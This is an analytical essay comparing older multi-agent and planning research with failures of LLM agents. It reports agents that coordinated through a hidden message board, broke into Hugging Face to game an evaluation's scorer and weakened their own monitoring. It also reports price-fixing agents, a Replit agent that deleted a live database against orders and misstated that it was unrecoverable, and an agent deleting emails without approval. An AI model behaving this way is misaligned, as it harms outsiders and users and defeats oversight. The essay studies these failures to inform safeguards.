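| Stopping too early | The commander flies home alone | Same mechanism, where one agent can end the team's work by itself |
| Not recognising when to stop | The company has no ammunition but doesn't end its mission | Same mechanism, where the system has no clear rule for when the task is over |
| Withholding information | A pilot doesn't report that it destroyed the vehicle | Same mechanism: nothing makes an agent pass on what it learns |
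| Ignoring another agent's input | Busy pilots miss the commander's instructions | Shared symptom: an LLM agent usually has the message in its context |
| Repeating completed steps | GRATE agents keep working on an obsolete goal | Shared symptom: the GRATE agents hadn't heard the news, while an LLM agent may repeat a step recorded in its own log |
| Acting differently from one's own reasoning | None in these teams | New: in STEAM, the rules that chose an action also triggered it |

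Stopping too early is the failure that most closely matches the earlier research. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. One fix let only the more senior agent end a discussion, which resembles STEAM's ban on ending a team activity privately.

Withheld information is a harder case. In one log, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a phone app through a specialist agent. The specialist had access to the required username format but didn't mention it, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Joint intentions alone would not have helped, because they oblige an agent to report only that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. STEAM could have handled it only if a developer had recorded that logging in depends on the username format. Nobody can list every such dependency in advance, which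 is the qualification problem again.

Joint intentions do not fix poor checking either, and they can spread its effects. If a STEAM pilot wrongly believes that the team has achieved its goal, it tells the others, and they all stop. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed its reviews because the code compiled, although nobody had checked that it followed the rules of chess.

### Better models or better organisation?

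Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough, because even capable people can fail in a badly structured organisation. To support this, they tested two changes to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. Clearer roles, including the rule about who may end a discussion, raised the success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new workflow, which sent the program back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied, raised it from 25.0% to 40.6%.

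These gains amount to three and five extra programs. The new workflow also gave the agents more attempts, so some of its benefit may come from extra computation. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the two changes added only 0.7 and 1.9 points. The researchers say the improvements aren't substantial and that ChatDev needs more thorough changes.

Their appendix contains a more informative comparison. They ran two open models in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, on 100 programming tasks each. Adding up the 14 kinds of failure gives these totals:

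| | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 801 | 580 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 293 | 213 |

The better model had about 63% fewer failures than the other in both MetaGPT and ChatDev, while MetaGPT had about 27% fewer than ChatDev with either model. So the model and the system both matter, and here the model mattered more. But one model was more than four times the size of the other, so we can't generalise from the exact proportions.

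How the agents were organised had a much larger effect on which failures occurred. With the Qwen model, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of its 100 runs, compared with 3 for MetaGPT. But MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev. The model's ability can't easily explain these differences, since both systems used the same model.

Newer models still have this problem. In January 2026, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues released CooperBench, a set of more than 600 tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same software. The features can conflict, so the agents need to coordinate, which they can do by sending each other messages. On average, their success rate was about 30% lower than when one agent built both features. The messages were often vague or badly timed. Agents also broke commitments to their partners and misjudged their partners' plans.

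GRATE*'s rules prohibited agents from departing from an announced plan without warning. The agents in CooperBench ran on models from 2025, and the gap may be smaller with current ones. A better model may well report a change of plan without a rule that requires it, and should be less likely to ignore a message or act against its own reasoning. But however capable an agent is, it can't take account of something only its partner has seen. Somebody still has to design the team so that this information reaches it, or train the agents to pass it on.

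### When does adding an agent help?

GRATE* agents avoided forming a team unless the job required one. An agent first counted the actions it couldn't do itself. If there were none, it worked alone, and if there were only a few, it asked for help with those and skipped the joint planning. It formed a full team only when the count exceeded a threshold set by the developer. It then chose as few members as possible, because each extra member meant more messages and another agent that might fail to do its part.

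Results from LLM agents support this caution. Cemri and colleagues tried to improve a pair of agents that worked on 200 school mathematics problems. One version gave the pair a clearer prompt that told them to check their answer. The other used three agents: a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

| Model | Original pair | Pair with a better prompt | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
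| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

With GPT-4, the small gain from the three-agent version wasn't statistically significant. With GPT-4o, the gain was significant, but the better prompt did just as well without a third agent.

Teams can help a great deal when a job splits into parts that agents can do at the same time. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers, each able to search for something different, outperformed a single agent by 90% on its internal test of research questions. But a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, so much of the gain may have come from the extra computation. Anthropic's engineers thought that most programming work was less suitable for teams because its parts depend on each other more.

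In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, all on the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents tended to help little, or even do harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds for newer models, some team failures will disappear as models improve, because a team will no longer be needed.

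## What happens when many agents interact without a common design?

The helicopter pilots and the ChatDev agents each had a designer who wanted them to succeed together, but many other agents share servers, markets and websites with programs that other people built for other purposes. Researchers who studied such populations from the late 1980s found that agents can cause sharp swings in the use of a resource even when each one behaves sensibly. Others proposed common rules to keep agents from interfering with each other. LLM agents have similar trouble in experiments. In July 2026, hundreds of LLM agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated organised themselves and broke into another company's systems, a kind of behaviour that earlier researchers had hardly considered.

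### Chasing the less busy server

In 1989 Jeffrey Kephart, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman, of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, modelled what they called a *computational ecosystem*, in which many programs choose between shared resources without central control. Each program picks the resource that looks best, based on information that may be out of date.

Suppose 100 agents share two identical servers, A and B, each of which slows down as more agents use it. In each round, half the agents on each server reconsider and choose the server that had fewer users in the latest count they have seen.

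| | Agents see the last round's count | Agents see a count one round older |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 64, B 36 | A 64, B 36 |
| Round 1 | A looks busy, so 32 move to B: A 32, B 68 | A looks busy, so 32 move to B: A 32, B 68 |
| Round 2 | B looks busy, so 34 move to A: A 66, B 34 | A still looks busy, so 16 more move to B: A 16, B 84 |
| Round 3 | A looks busy, so 33 move to B: A 33, B 67 | B looks busy, so 42 move to A: A 58, B 42 |

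If the agents had moved one at a time and seen live counts, 14 would have left A and the rest would have stayed, with 50 on each server. Instead, A's share keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds of the agents. With the older counts, the swings are larger, and A has 79 agents after round 4.

In the original model, agents reconsider at random times. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equation for f, the fraction of agents using the first resource:

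df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

Here α is the rate at which agents reconsider, and ρ is the probability that an agent then prefers the first resource. Because information is delayed, ρ depends on how many agents were using each resource some time ago. If the agents have perfect, current information, they settle where both resources give equal payoffs. With a long enough delay, f can oscillate or, for some payoffs, become chaotic.

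In 1991, Hogg and Huberman damped the swings by making the agents more diverse. They let agents use information of different ages, and let the strategies that earned more attract more agents. But when Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 such agents, the system still had sudden bursts of instability. Many mixtures of strategies keep the system stable, so the agents drift among them until they reach one that doesn't.

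This remedy also requires control over how the agents make decisions, which nobody has when the agents have different owners. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, therefore changed the resource instead, so that it rejects some requests at random, and more of them when it is busy. In their simulation, 20 customers chose between two checkouts. Information that was 100 time units old raised the average time per job from 160 to 167 units and the standard deviation from 4 to 8. With random rejections, the average was 161 and the standard deviation 6, although customers had to resend about a third of their requests.

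Some problems of this kind remain even when all the agents have the same overall goal. Hogg (1995) showed in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* that limited information alone can lead agents to contribute too little to something that benefits them all.

### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for rules that would prevent conflicts between agents, which they called *social laws*. Their example was a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and the robots would get little done if they had to negotiate at every encounter. But if every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

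Researchers worked out laws for robots moving on a square grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. The simplest law requires every robot to keep moving around one fixed loop that passes through every point. This prevents collisions even if the robots can't sense each other. But on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, a robot might need nearly a million steps to reach the point just behind it.

A better law assumes that robots can sense others one step away and that there are few of them, perhaps 30 on a grid of this size. It lays one-way streets over the grid, with rows running alternately left and right and columns alternately up and down. The first robot to reach a junction goes first. A robot may turn only a few times before it enters the block that contains its destination, where stricter rules keep the robots in order of arrival. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid of n by n points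 then takes about t + 2n steps, plus an amount that matters less as the grid grows. On this grid, a trip of 1,000 steps would take roughly 3,000. Each robot can still choose its destinations and the order in which it visits them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz then asked whether a computer could find such laws by itself. In their general model, a law forbids certain actions in certain states. A law is *useful* if an agent can always get from any important state to any other by a legal plan, whatever the other agents do within the law. Other agents can foil the plan if the law is too lax, and the agent has no legal plan if the law is too strict.

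They proved that finding a useful law is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. This is less of an obstacle because a designer has to find the law only once, before the agents start. An algorithm can also find a law quickly if an agent's state divides into a small number of parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

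The guarantees hold only if every agent obeys the rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what a few disobedient agents could do, and Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that obedience may be irrational when the agents have different designers. For example, a robot short on time gains by driving the wrong way down an empty street.

### Norms, institutions and reputation

Later researchers tried three main ways to govern agents that might not obey.

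In this literature, a *norm* is an obligation or prohibition that an agent can break, usually at the risk of a penalty. If jumping a queue gains a self-interested agent £5 and the fine is £10, the agent will wait its turn only if it expects to be caught more than half the time.

An *electronic institution* is software that enforces the rules of an interaction. In 1997, Pablo Noriega modelled an early one on the fish auction in the Spanish town of Blanes. In later versions, every agent communicates through a go-between program that passes on only the messages the rules allow at that point, so an agent can't bid before the auction opens. But the go-between can't stop two buyers from agreeing elsewhere to keep the price down.

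A *reputation system* collects reports of how agents have behaved, so that others can avoid the dishonest ones. It can work without any authority over the agents, but a dishonest agent may be able to return under a new name, and the reports may be false.

Researchers tested norms mostly in simulations. Electronic institutions reached the prototype stage, with a system for bidding in wholesale fish auctions. The best evidence for reputation comes from people. In a controlled experiment on eBay, Paul Resnick and colleagues found in 2006 that buyers paid about 8% more to an established seller than to the same seller under new names. Tests with software agents were more artificial. In a competition that ran from 2006 to 2008, for example, simulated art appraisers bought opinions from each other and had to decide whom to trust. The organisers had fixed what an appraiser could do, so the contest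 couldn't test whether agents would find a way around the rules.

Another option, from economics, is to accept that agents are selfish and choose rules that limit the harm. In the Kelly mechanism, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. If two agents bid £30 and £10 for 100 units, they get 75 and 25. Agents that consider their own effect on the price may use the resource inefficiently. However, in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) cite a proof that the total benefit is still at least three quarters of the best possible.

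### Deadlock among LLM agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting agents into three classes. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In *conflict*, agents have goals that clash. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, usually at someone else's expense. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared standards can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion are harder to fix because they follow from the agents' goals.

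Miscoordination is the easiest of these to test. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. An LLM played each philosopher and could not talk to the others. Each setup had 20 or 30 runs.

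| Agent | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns | Meals per step when all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% | 0.303 |

The deadlock rates overstate how badly the models did. A run counts as deadlocked if, at any step, every fork is taken and no philosopher holds two, even though the philosophers could put their forks down again. With three of the models, the philosophers ate about one and a half times as many meals as they did with random choices, despite more deadlocks. Claude Opus 4.5's high deadlock rate when agents took turns came mostly from agents that kept waiting until time ran out.

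For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks, the researchers then told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. Deadlocks fell from 90% to none in 20 runs. This instruction is a very simple social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense. Three rounds of discussion before each move also eliminated deadlocks, but a single round lowered the rate only to 87%, probably because all the agents announced their intentions at once and could not adjust them.

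GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini under identical rules, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far when they conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. Still, the old failure recurs through the same mechanism, in which identical agents in identical positions make the same choice. A rule that treats them differently solves the problem. The experiment doesn't address Tennenholtz's worry about obedience, because one experimenter wrote every agent's prompt and no agent had anything to gain from breaking the rule.

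### Overload and price-fixing

In the El Farol problem, people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't crowded. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave three or four LLM agents a version of this problem. In each round, every agent saw the recent attendance figures and chose whether to request one unit of a limited resource. If three agents sharing one unit had each requested it at random with a probability of one third (capacity divided by the number of agents), they would have overloaded the system in 25.9% of rounds. Across all setups, the smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%.

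Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning. Agents that draw the same conclusion from the same figures act together, as in Kephart's model. But the scoring explains much of the result without assuming similar reasoning. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and there was room, or if it held back and the system was overloaded. With three agents and one unit, a request wins only if neither of the other agents makes one, and holding back wins only if both do. If each of the others requests with probability p, these chances are (1 − p)² and p², which are equal when p is one half. Agents that request with that probability overload the system in half of all rounds. The same calculation for four agents and two units gives overloads in about 57% of rounds.

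So the smaller models behaved roughly like selfish agents choosing independently. The larger models' 72.5% suggests that their choices were correlated, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison didn't control for every other difference between the runs. Several of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, were also old. In an earlier experiment, described in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to each other, and attendance settled only slightly above capacity.

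In markets, the worry is that agents will collude. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that GPT-4 agents setting prices in a simulated market soon charged above competitive levels, although nobody had told them to collude. In February 2026 the company Andon Labs described a simulation in which LLM agents ran competing vending machines. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as possible, recruited its competitors to fix prices. Neither result should have surprised auction theorists, who had long studied collusion among bidders.

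### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Some agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored its results so they could make cheating look legitimate. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside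 their assigned tasks. According to Greenblatt's separate summary (2026), most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer.

The agents soon organised themselves. During its active periods, one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others set up personal mailboxes, claimed ownership of shared files, and posted "hold" and "veto" messages to stop work that might interfere with their own. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

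These conventions sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later thanked the teammate. At other times the conventions were nearly useless. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold.

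Older research had anticipated this part of what happened fairly well. Social laws were meant to prevent conflicts like those over shared files, and Shoham and Tennenholtz had asked whether agents could arrive at such laws by trial and error. The July agents did so within days, probably helped a good deal by what their models had learned about how people organise. But their rules protected only the group's work, not outsiders. One agent came across some access and reasoned that it was free to explore it because nobody on the board had posted a hold.

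Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is harder to explain with the older theories. Research on self-interested agents suggests that most would read the board and contribute little, as in Hogg's shared-good problem. The agents who helped often gave up little, because recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and some agents already believed that their own attempts were spoiled.

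The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates they could cover and could redact what they published. The counts are therefore approximate, but the records clearly show that the agents coordinated on a large scale.

The multi-agent researchers of the 1980s and 1990s did not foresee that agents might coordinate when their designers wanted them not to. Their programs could cooperate only through languages and procedures built for the purpose, so the researchers concentrated on making coordination possible. LLM agents can all read ordinary text, so they can coordinate wherever one can write and another can read. Hammond and colleagues had included collusion in their classification more than a year before the incident, but OpenAI's isolation still failed because its designers had not allowed for an indirect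 effect, a problem that a STRIPS programmer would have recognised. An action that the agents had permission to take also left traces that other agents could see.

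## How was an agent to be kept from doing harm on the way to its goal?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to do well in an evaluation, and they harmed another company along the way. Planning researchers had long known that a program may reach its goal by destroying something nobody thought to mention. In 1994 two researchers designed a planner that leaves forbidden steps out of its plans. A few years later, a research group in California gave its members software assistants and found that an agent also needs a policy for when to leave a decision to a person. Users of LLM agents often try to forbid actions or keep decisions for themselves with a sentence in the prompt, such as "don't delete anything" or "ask me first", but agents have sometimes deleted things anyway.

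### Constraints that a planner can't break

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts with two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting someone's irreplaceable documents. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

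Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule that were simpler than scoring every outcome and having the planner look for the best plan. They decided against scoring because the planner might have to examine every possible plan.

A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. If the condition holds for an object at the start, it must still hold for that object after every step of the plan. The agent doesn't have to correct existing violations. For example, if the constraint protects the privacy of certain files, the agent must not make a private file readable, but it can ignore one that was already readable. An agent can satisfy any set of these constraints by doing nothing, so every set is consistent.

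Under a *restore* constraint, an agent may change a condition on the way to its goal but must return it to its original state by the end. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards.

The user's request ranks below dont-disturb constraints but above restore constraints. The agent therefore refuses a job it can't do without breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it will do a job even if it can't restore what it changed afterwards.

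Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If an effect might break one, the planner has four options.

| Option | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | The action makes a file readable, but the file was readable anyway |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can prevent | A move overwrites any file of the same name, so the planner renames the old file first |
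| Evade | Another step can keep the constraint true | The planner backs up a file before deleting it |
| Refuse | None of the others works | The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way |

The planner deals with restore constraints only after it has found a plan that reaches the goal. It then adds a clean-up goal for each condition the plan disturbs, and drops any clean-up goal it can't achieve.

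### Cleaning a disk with and without the constraints

Suppose a 100 GB disk holds 95 GB and the goal is to get below 90 GB. The only file large enough to free that much space is 8 GB of experimental data with no backup. A tape drive is available but locked. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint here is that every file must either be on tape or still exist. The restore constraint is that the tape drive must be locked again when the agent finishes.

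The planner considers deleting the file, which would break the constraint unless the file is on tape. It can't disavow this effect, because the file existed at the start, or confront it, because deleting a file removes it under all conditions. But it can evade the problem by adding "the file is on tape" as a subgoal.

| Constraints | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | delete the data | 87 GB used, data lost |
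| dont-disturb | unlock the drive, copy the data to tape, delete the data | 87 GB used, data on tape, drive unlocked |
| dont-disturb and restore | unlock the drive, copy the data to tape, delete the data, lock the drive | 87 GB used, data on tape, drive locked |
| Both, but with no tape drive | none | 95 GB used, data safe |

Each check is quick, but the constraints can make the search for a plan take much longer, because the only safe plan may be long or may not exist.

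The constraint protects the data only against the dangers its author thought of. An action that emptied the file without deleting it would pass the check, because the file would still exist.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged other limits. Their planner needs complete and correct information about the starting state, and it assumes that only the agent changes the world. Each action description must list every effect, which leaves the ramification problem to whoever writes the descriptions. The clean-up stage can fail because the planner chose a messy method in the first stage when a clean one was available. This didn't happen in the cases they tried, and they thought this was because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

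They also had no efficient way to stop an agent from wasting resources, since finding the plan that uses the least may again mean examining every plan. They expected users to be extremely annoyed by an agent that also tried to prevent any harm it would allow by not acting. Such an agent might also neglect its work to keep checking for danger.

### The Electric Elves and their mistakes

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used software assistants of their own in a project called Electric Elves. Each assistant was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, and could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user to give a talk, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. The assistants coordinated through STEAM, the teamwork program that Milind Tambe had built for simulated helicopters.

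A Friday often didn't know whether its user would make it to a meeting. The user knew, but might not answer. At first, each Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which the Friday decided by itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, an article that first appeared in 2002, list four of the resulting mistakes:

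- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

None of these was a disaster, but they show why "ask, and act if nobody answers" is a poor rule. It doesn't account for how bad a wrong guess would be or how easily the agent could get more time.

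### When to hand a decision back

The replacement was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handovers and delays. For example, an agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting if it hears nothing, and decide by itself only if there is still no answer. Scerri and colleagues compared strategies by their expected utility. Without delays, this is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting until then. Postponing the meeting adds its own penalty but lowers W.

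The choice depends on the agent's own competence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the user's answer is worth 10 points. There is a 50% chance that it comes within five minutes and, if it doesn't, an 80% chance that it comes in the next 15. The agent loses 1 point by waiting the first five minutes. It loses another 12 by waiting the next 15, or only 2 if it postpones the meeting.

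| Strategy | The agent's guess is worth 1 | The agent's guess is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Ask and wait 20 minutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, decide after another 15 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

An agent should decide at once if it guesses well. Otherwise, it should ask, and accept some loss to gain extra time before it falls back on its own guess.

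The Fridays computed their strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. The method accounted for later consequences, so the Fridays could choose one long delay over many short ones. The researchers also penalized a fourth postponement of the same meeting heavily enough to rule it out. The new system made many thousands of decisions over several months, and its developers judged them consistently sensible.

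Users of Electric Elves still wanted more control, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions. A penalty in the agent's calculation makes an action unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The group's retrospective, *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), says the project also taught them about privacy and office social norms.

### Side effects in machine learning

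AI safety researchers returned to the disk-cleaning problem in 2016, mainly for agents that learn from rewards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but no one can list everything else the robot might break.

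A footnote connects this to the frame problem, which is closely related. A STRIPS planner assumes that an action leaves the vase alone if the action's description doesn't mention it, but the planner is free to break the vase if the goal doesn't mention it.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty for changing the world, so that nobody would have to list the changes to avoid, but such a penalty proved hard to define. An agent penalized for every difference from the starting state will also try to stop other people from changing things. One could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box is dangerous if it suddenly does nothing. Penalizing the agent's influence has problems too. On one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because it has only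 two settings.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned the problem into a small test. An agent on a grid has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route leaves it movable. The agent's reward covers only speed and reaching the goal, but a hidden score also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. The two learning algorithms tested earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden score, unsurprisingly, since nothing in either algorithm or its reward discouraged trapping the box.

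Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni's article near the end of their paper, among earlier calls for safety research, but not in their discussion of side effects. Leike and colleagues cite it as an example of writing out safety constraints explicitly, an approach they call "labor-intensive and brittle".

### Side effects in planning, again

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought the problem back to classical planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They took it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they quote at length. They write that planning researchers seem to have overlooked incomplete goals, and they don't cite Weld and Etzioni.

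Their approach adds to the 1994 constraints by treating a side effect as harmful if it stops someone else from reaching a goal. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. The planner adds a penalty to a plan's score for every goal the plan puts out of reach, then looks for the plan with the lowest score.

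| What the planner minimises | Facts changed beyond the goal | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 17 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| The number of facts changed | 13 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| The number of goals blocked | not reported | 1 of 3 | 38.0 seconds |

Changing fewer facts didn't help the animals at all here, which is a good argument against measuring harm by the amount of change. It also matters whose goals the planner considers. For example, a tall robot can still reach an object it puts on a high shelf, but shorter agents can't.

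The method requires someone to tell the planner which goals other agents may have, and the planner's description of the world must contain the relevant facts. For example, a planner that can't represent a broken vase can't plan to avoid breaking one. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the truck has finished.

Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, built planners that keep a given condition false throughout the plan. This requirement is stricter than dont-disturb, which tolerates violations that existed at the start. The planners learn during the search which situations make the forbidden condition unavoidable, so they can backtrack earlier.

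### LLM agents that deleted the wrong thing

The best-known case involves Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs apps. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it then deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

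In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when a query returned no results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also wrote that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced two measures that don't depend on the model following an instruction: Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one, and would add a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change code.

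Lemkin had explicitly ruled out changes, whereas the software agent in Weld and Etzioni's disk example deleted the documents because nobody had mentioned them. Their planner enforced any dont-disturb constraint it was given. Replit's agent received the constraint as text and was still able to delete the database.

A case from February 2026 is closer to the original problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave LLM agents their own email accounts and let other researchers try to make them misbehave. One agent agreed to delete a confidential email but had no command for deleting a single message, so it reset its whole local email setup. The message was still on the provider's server, so the agent had broken its owner's email setup without achieving the goal.

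An agent can also lose the instruction that should have restrained it. In the same month Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how the open-source agent OpenClaw had started deleting messages from Yue's inbox. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, and this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, and the shortened context no longer contained the instruction. Yue couldn't stop the agent by phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

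Yue's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a rerun with the instruction restored. The agent might have ignored the instruction anyway, as Replit's did.

Single incidents don't show how often agents do such things. In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, in which one LLM simulates the tools that another one uses, so that a destructive action harms nobody. Its 144 tasks leave out something that a careful assistant would check or ask about. Even the safest agent they tested took a risky action in 23.9% of cases, according to an automatic evaluator. The models are far out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but the test's design closely matches Weld and Etzioni's concern.

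### Does "do not delete" work as a constraint?

A planner with dont-disturb constraints excludes forbidden actions from its plans, provided that its action descriptions are right, whereas a prompt that forbids an action only makes it less likely. The difference is small for any one decision but grows over many. If an agent obeys the instruction 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 independent opportunities to break it, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

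A developer can keep the instruction from disappearing by storing it outside the part of the context that the harness compresses and adding it to every prompt. This would probably have helped in Yue's case, but it wouldn't have been enough in Lemkin's because it doesn't make the agent obey.

A program outside the model can come much closer to a real constraint. The simplest version is a database account with no permission to delete, which corresponds to the planner's "refuse". A more useful version allows a deletion only after confirming that a recent backup exists. This is Weld and Etzioni's tape constraint, and it lets the agent finish the job by making a backup first.

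A developer can protect a file or database more reliably by setting permissions on it than by filtering the agent's commands. An LLM agent with access to a command line can delete a file in many ways, for example by writing a short program that overwrites it, and a filter that looks for the usual delete command will miss most of them. Permissions apply whichever command the agent uses. The agent must also be unable to change those permissions. The risk that it would try is realistic, given that some of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring.

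Asking a person for approval is the other common safeguard, but the lesson from the Electric Elves needs adjusting here. Scerri and colleagues predicted that most strategies for a Friday agent should end with the agent deciding, because the user's colleagues were waiting and a wrong guess about a meeting did limited harm. When an agent is considering deleting a database, a delay usually does little harm and a mistake can do a great deal, so by the same calculation the agent should keep waiting. It should never treat the user's silence as permission for an irreversible action.

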